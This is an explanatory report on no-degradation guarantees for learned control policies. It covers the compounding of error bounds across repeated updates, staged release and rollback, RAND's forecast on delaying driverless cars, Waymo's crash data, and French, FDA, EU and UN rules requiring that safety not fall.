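In Decima's case, Khilji and colleagues could not reconstruct the original comparison. Decima's developers had reported a 21 per cent improvement over well-tuned scheduling rules on a cluster of 25 machines. The code they released contains a simulator but neither that cluster nor the strongest of those rules. Khilji and colleagues measured a 3.0 per cent improvement over the best conventional scheduler that came with the code. They also wrote a stronger scheduler, which Decima beat in every condition they tested. The smaller improvement doesn't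 show that the original figure was wrong.

Khilji and colleagues registered nine predictions, one for each controller under each of the three disturbances. Before running any disturbed test, they recorded the comparator, the measure, the size of the disturbance, the expected direction and the statistical test in a time-stamped document. This stopped them from choosing a comparison after seeing which one supported their view. They ran each test on 30 matched workloads and corrected for the greater chance of a false result when running nine tests instead of one.

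They predicted that the disturbances would hurt the learned controllers more than the conventional ones, and counted a prediction as correct if the learned controller ended up worse than its comparator. Seven of the nine predictions failed. These failures are evidence against the claim that the disturbances would make the learned controllers perform worse than the comparators supplied with them. They don't show that learned controllers cope well with disturbances, because a learned controller can stay ahead simply because its comparator copes worse.

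That is what happened to Rossi's simple rule, and partly to DeepRM's comparator. In 69 per cent of steps, delayed readings led the comparator to choose an action that was no longer possible, and the test then made it do nothing. A more forgiving version of the test cut DeepRM's advantage by 63 per cent. Decima was far ahead at the registered delay, but at a quarter of that delay the conventional scheduler won 24 of 30 runs. The two correct predictions, both about the Rossi controller, are weak evidence too, because that controller was already behind before any disturbance.

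The study covers only three controllers, all in simulators that leave out much of what happens in a real data centre. It gives good reason to distrust the published margins, but it can't show whether learned controllers would do better or worse in production. The practical remedy is to compare a new policy with the controller the operator already runs, in its current configuration, and to choose the measures and conditions before seeing the results.

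### Twenty updates later

A guarantee with a 5 per cent error probability covers one update. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues originally wrote that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ, however large k was, where δ is the error probability for each round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1, because the chance that at least one of several errors occurs is no more than the sum of their separate chances.

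With δ = 0.05 and 20 updates, the original formula limits the chance of at least one error to 10 per cent. The corrected formula gives a limit of 100 per cent, which is no protection. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 64 per cent, the same as for a search that tests 20 slightly worse policies. Thomas notes that this lower figure may not apply, because the rounds share training data and so are not independent. The erratum left open whether it holds anyway.

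An operator who plans 20 updates can keep the total risk to 5 per cent by allowing each one 0.25 per cent. Each update then needs at most about twice as much data as a single test at 5 per cent. If the number of updates is unknown, the operator can allow 2.5 per cent for the first and halve the allowance for each one after that. The total never exceeds 5 per cent, but the twentieth update could need more than five times as much data as the single test.

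Frequent updates are common, partly because the world changes. Thomas and colleagues mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason. At a 5 per cent error rate per update, a company that retrains daily could accept about 18 bad policies a year.

Reusing test data makes the stated error probability only approximate, though it was a reasonable compromise in two cases. Thomas and colleagues recommend a version of their repeated procedure that keeps old test data for later rounds, even though those data have already influenced the choice of candidate policies. They expect the resulting error to be small compared with how conservative their strictest bound is. Chandak and colleagues also reuse test data and found the error negligible compared with the error from ignoring change.

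Even if every guarantee is correct, the permitted losses compound when each release becomes the baseline for the next. With a limit of 1 per cent per update, 20 updates could lower performance by 18 per cent (0.99²⁰ = 0.818). Applying the same limit against the original baseline instead would cap the total loss at 1 per cent.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety limits. It first certifies a region of policy settings that meet the limits on an original task, then moves every later update back into that region, so repeated updates can't carry the policy out of it. In two small grid worlds, this kept the policy safe on the original task while it learned new ones, whereas methods that only discouraged large changes did not. The certificate covers only situations like those in the original data and doesn't limit losses in reward.

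A fixed baseline protects users less once updates have improved the policy. If performance has risen from 100 to 130 and the limit is 1 per cent below the original, a new version that scores 99 still passes, although it performs 24 per cent worse than the current one. Thomas and colleagues use a fixed baseline in their experiments because it suits an owner who is deciding whether to let an algorithm adjust an existing policy. They also mention the latest policy, or the best so far, as possible baselines. An operator can set one limit relative to the original policy and another relative to the current version, and require each update to meet both.

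Another option is to accept an update only if it is better by a positive margin. Cai and colleagues prove that if the error probabilities of all the updates add up to at most 5 per cent, the total improvement is, with 95 per cent confidence, at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. This holds even if the updates aren't independent. If the mix of tasks changes along the way, they subtract an allowance for the change, which can cancel the gains.

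The original baseline also needs fresh measurements as conditions change. If a controller scored 100 five years ago but would score 90 in today's conditions, a new one that scores 95 is an improvement, yet it would fail a test against the old figure. If conditions have become easier, a worse controller could pass. The operator therefore has to keep the old controller working and run it occasionally, or at least keep estimating how it would perform.

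## Is the guarantee a true precondition, and what does it cost?

A no-degradation guarantee isn't strictly a precondition for deployment, because operators have put learned policies into use without one. Most operators and regulators ask for evidence that the new system is at least as good as the old one, and accept evidence well short of proof. An advance guarantee is still worthwhile for some systems, mainly those where a bad policy does permanent harm that takes a long time to show.

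### Four claims about necessity

"The guarantee is a precondition" can mean any of four things:

- Nobody can sensibly deploy a learned policy without a formal guarantee.
- Operators in fact refuse to deploy one without a formal guarantee.
- Operators require evidence that the new policy is about as good as the old one, but not a proof.
- Operators ought to require a formal guarantee.

The claim that a guarantee is strictly necessary is the easiest to reject, because DeepMind's cooling controller and Microsoft's QO-Advisor both went live without a formal one. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that the cooling controller would keep future sensor readings within their limits. Zhang and colleagues say that how to avoid regressions is still an open question, and QO-Advisor's validation model reduces the risk without removing it.

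Operators also can't demand proof of everything, because every guarantee rests on assumptions that they can support with evidence but can't prove. An operator who demanded proof of those assumptions too would never deploy a new controller, and couldn't have justified deploying the existing one.

Daoudi and colleagues call guarantees on the learning process a precondition for deployment. Their case is stronger when a policy keeps learning after release, because nobody can test a policy that doesn't exist yet. The operator can only constrain the process that will produce it. But hard limits on actions and a fallback controller can also do this, and they are not no-degradation guarantees.

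Operators often accept less than they ask for. Zhang and colleagues call regressions unacceptable for critical workloads, yet Microsoft switched QO-Advisor on by default with no way to rule them out. The cooling controller was under strict limits, but small breaches were permitted. This evidence is biased, though, because it comes from deployments that went ahead. An operator who kept the old controller for lack of a proof would have had little to publish.

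These cases best fit the claim that operators want evidence of parity but not a proof. Operators also commit more resources when they want stronger evidence. Microsoft, for example, set its budget for trial runs in proportion to how strictly it wanted to avoid regressions. Whether operators should demand more depends on what other protections they have.

### How far the substitutes go

Staged release, shadow running, rollback and human override are the usual alternatives to an advance guarantee. Each protects against some losses but does little about others.

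A staged release limits how many people a bad policy can affect at once, but it doesn't always reduce the harm done before anyone notices. Suppose a new policy causes 20 per cent more accidents than the old one, and the operator withdraws it when the count is three standard errors above the number expected under the old policy. Accident counts vary by roughly the square root of the expected number, so the operator has to wait until the old policy would have caused 225 accidents (0.2 × 225 = 3 × √225). By then the new policy has caused 270, or 45 extra. The number of extra accidents is the same whether the new policy handles 1 per cent of traffic or 10 per cent, because the smaller release takes ten times as long to reach the threshold. If the new policy is only 5 per cent worse, the extra accidents rise to 180.

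Staging helps more when reports arrive late. If accident reports take three months to reach the operator, the policy keeps causing extra accidents for three months after enough have happened to show the problem. A release a tenth of the size causes a tenth as many in that time. An operator can also detect a problem sooner by counting minor incidents, if these rise along with serious ones.

Shadow running, in which the new policy makes decisions but doesn't act on them, exposes nobody to harm, but it can't show whether performance would fall.

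Rollback works well when losses are visible and temporary, but it can't reverse an injury or a ruined harvest. It also requires the old system to stay in working order, which is easy for software but harder for a taxi firm that has dismissed its drivers.

Human override depends on someone noticing the problem in time. The staff of a cooling plant have several minutes to switch off a controller, but a passenger can't correct a steering error within a second. European Union rules require fully automated vehicles to let passengers request a controlled stop, and also to make that stop by themselves when a failure prevents them from driving, so safety doesn't depend on a passenger's reaction.

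### Where an advance guarantee adds most

How much an advance guarantee adds depends largely on whether the operator can reverse a loss, how soon the loss shows, how much useful data exists beforehand, and how good the baseline is.

| System | Can the operator reverse a loss? | How soon does it show? | Useful data before release | Baseline | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search or recommendation | Mostly | Hours for large drops, weeks for small ones | Plentiful if choices were partly random | Often well tuned | Live test on a share of users |
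| Recurring database job | Mostly | One run for large drops, many for small ones | Repeat runs outside production | Usually good | Trial runs and rollback |
| Cooling plant | Wasted energy is lost but cheap; worn machines are costly | Weeks for energy, years for wear | Little if the old rules were fixed | Varies with tuning | Hard limits and alternating days |
| Treatment rule | Often not | Months or years | Sometimes large, if doctors' choices varied | Often strong | Advance guarantee, then a trial |
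| Driverless car | Not after a death or serious injury | At once for a crash, slowly for a change in the crash rate | Little on rare crashes | Mixed | Fallback, limited release and monitoring |

An advance guarantee adds most for a treatment rule of this kind, because live monitoring would detect the harm too late, rollback wouldn't repair it, and the records may be varied enough to support a useful bound. With a good standard of care, there is also more to lose and less to gain from a change.

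It adds least for a website, where a small live test measures real users and a bound relies on assumptions about them.

Driverless cars are a hard case because a guarantee would be valuable, but the data needed to support one don't exist before release. The operator has to choose between keeping the old system and releasing the new one in a restricted form that will produce the missing evidence.

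### What it costs to demand proof

Proving a guarantee takes time and data. A learner under a no-degradation constraint also loses some reward by returning to the baseline, and a cautious recommender such as Safe OPG may hardly ever show a new film. These drawbacks recur with every update.

A strict test also rejects good policies. Suppose an operator considers 100 new policies, of which 30 are 2 per cent better than the baseline and 70 are 2 per cent worse. The operator's test passes half of the better policies and 5 per cent of the worse ones, so it approves about 15 good policies and three or four bad ones. If the operator lowers the error probability from 5 to 0.5 per cent without collecting more data, the test passes almost no bad policies but only 18 per cent of the good ones, or about five. The stricter test therefore prevents about three bad releases and blocks about ten good ones,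 which is worthwhile only if a 2 per cent drop does at least three times as much harm as a 2 per cent gain does good.

Requiring the guarantee does the most harm when the baseline is poor, because the baseline's losses continue while the operator waits for proof. Human driving is the best-known example. American road crashes killed more than 35,000 people in 2015, according to *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), a press release from RAND, an American research organisation.

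### RAND's forecast and its weak points

*Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated how many American lives would be lost by delaying their use. It compared a policy that allows the vehicles once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The report modelled 500 scenarios that varied when the vehicles arrive, how fast people adopt them and how fast they improve. In the model, earlier use let the vehicles improve sooner.

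In the long term, waiting to introduce autonomous vehicles did not save lives in any of the conditions explored. At best, the number of deaths was about the same, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that earlier introduction could save thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

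A rough calculation shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose human drivers alone would cause 35,000 deaths a year. Automated vehicles that are 10 per cent safer and do a tenth of the driving save 350 lives a year, or 3,500 over ten years. Now suppose the early start also brings forward by ten years the time when vehicles are 75 per cent safer and do half of the driving. That saves 35,000 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 13,125 lives a year, or about 131,000 over the ten years. Nearly all of the benefit comes from faster improvement and adoption rather than from the first vehicles being slightly safer.

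The result therefore depends on the assumption that public use makes vehicles improve sooner. If supervised test drives and simulation could improve them just as quickly, waiting would do far less harm. An early release could also slow adoption if a few widely reported deaths turned the public or legislators against the technology.

The model also assumes that the vehicles' safety at release is known, whereas a real regulator has to estimate it. RAND's own earlier research found that proving safety by road testing before deployment would take decades or longer. If vehicles that look 10 per cent safer are really 20 per cent more dangerous, having them do a tenth of the driving would cause 700 extra deaths a year instead of preventing 350. Early release would increase deaths on average if the chance of such a mistake were above one in three and nobody withdrew the vehicles. Good monitoring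 would make the loss much smaller, because at that scale a 20 per cent rise in deaths would be detectable within about a month, after roughly 45 extra deaths.

This forecast doesn't justify dropping every demand for prior assurance, though people sometimes cite it for that purpose. Even RAND's most permissive policy requires vehicles to be 10 per cent safer than the average driver, which is stricter than parity. The model gives a reason not to wait for a very large improvement, but no reason to release vehicles that are less safe than human drivers or whose safety is unknown.

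### The measured record of driverless taxis

Automated driving has spread more slowly than many people predicted a decade ago, and the best evidence so far comes from taxi fleets in a few cities. By the end of June 2026, driverless taxis run by the American company Waymo had covered about 271 million miles in five areas. The company reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious or worse injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were 82 per cent less frequent, which implies about 78 against an expected 435.

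Chance can't explain a difference this large. With three observed crashes, the 95 per cent upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8, so if the human benchmark is right, the true rate would still be at least 86 per cent below the human one. The benchmark is the less certain part. Waymo made the comparison itself, and Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete.

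The overall figure could hide regressions in some places or for some people. Waymo's cars had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance if the rate there matched the overall average, which is far too few to judge Atlanta separately. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles gives some reassurance about different road users. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82 per cent less frequent.

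Waymo's driving record also provides an estimate of the harm a delay would cause. The company estimates that its cars, driving just over 4 million miles a week, prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. It based this on an earlier comparison that showed 92 per cent fewer such crashes. Stopping a service of that size for a year would therefore lead to about 46 more serious-injury crashes, if people drove the same miles themselves.

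These results support RAND's view that automated vehicles can be much safer than human drivers. They don't test its advice to release vehicles that are only 10 per cent safer, because Waymo's measured advantage is far larger. A regulator who required this evidence before allowing any driverless trips would never have received it, because it comes from those trips.

### The French rule that safety must not fall

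French transport law applies a principle called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, or "at least equivalent overall") to metros, trams and some secondary railways. A new system, or a change to an existing one, must be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and other people as the existing system or comparable ones. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the government office that oversees these systems, describes the aim as non-regression.

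The principle has no numerical tolerance. STRMTG considers a purely statistical proof inappropriate for a whole transport system, because too many factors interact. An operator can instead follow recognised technical standards, compare the system with an existing one, or analyse each possible accident in detail. For projects that need authorisation, an approved independent assessor evaluates the argument, and state officials approve the safety files.

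The word "overall" allows an operator to make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a strength in another, within limits. Fewer accidents involving single pedestrians can't offset a higher risk of a derailment or another accident that could injure many people at once. The operator also can't claim credit for passengers who switch from cars. A new tram that caused one more death a year than the old one would fail even if it prevented five road deaths a year by attracting drivers. STRMTG's reason is that such credits would gradually lower the safety of public transport.

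The same principle applies to automated road transport, under rules explained in STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025). A system used for comparison must have run for at least two years with good results, and matching one that experience has shown to be unsafe isn't enough. The comparison must also account for improved technical standards, so a copy of an old system may fail even though it is no less safe than the original. If no comparable system exists, the developer carries out a specific safety study.

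The guide also gives no credit for moving people from ordinary road transport to automated transport. RAND's main reason for early release is that replacing human drivers would save lives, but a French operator can't use that benefit to excuse a weakness in an automated shuttle.

French rules for ordinary railways use related wording. *Décret n° 2022-664* (2022) requires certain local passenger lines to be at least as safe overall as they already are, or as comparable lines are. On the main network, *Décret n° 2019-525 du 27 mai 2019*, as in force in April 2026, relies on common European minimum levels of safety. The national rail safety authority can order changes to operating rules that fail to maintain the level of safety. Under *Arrêté du 9 décembre 2021*, a railway company may depart from recommended technical solutions if it verifies that safety stays at the same level in all reasonably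 foreseeable conditions.

### Planned updates to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled medical device get approval for future updates in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025) recommends that the maker's plan describe the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. A change can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

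The FDA asks for reasonable assurance that the device will remain safe and effective, and sets no single margin for all products. The company proposes the tests, the FDA judges them in advance, and the company then applies them to each update. The FDA therefore approves a procedure for producing new versions. Small permitted losses can add up here too, unless the plan also compares each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

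### Driverless cars and the competent driver

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles require them to be free of unreasonable risk "when compared with comparable transport services and situations". The manufacturer defines the criteria for acceptable risk, using any available data on accidents and the performance of careful human drivers. National approval authorities, or technical services acting for them, assess the manufacturer's safety argument with targeted spot checks and tests.

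A footnote suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on European accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. They could hardly prove by driving before release that a system meets the suggested limit. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or almost seven years for a thousand cars that each drove 12 hours a day. Waymo's 271 million miles come to only about 14 million hours if its cars average 20 miles an hour.

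New United Nations rules compare automated vehicles with a person instead of a transport service, requiring them to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving. This standard is higher than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but it is also harder to measure. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they define such a driver and doesn't recommend any one method.

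The UN rules don't set a single pass mark either. The manufacturer must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and monitor and report on the vehicles' performance in use.

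A UN forum approved the rules in June 2026, but one part, the regulation that lets countries recognise one another's approvals, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.
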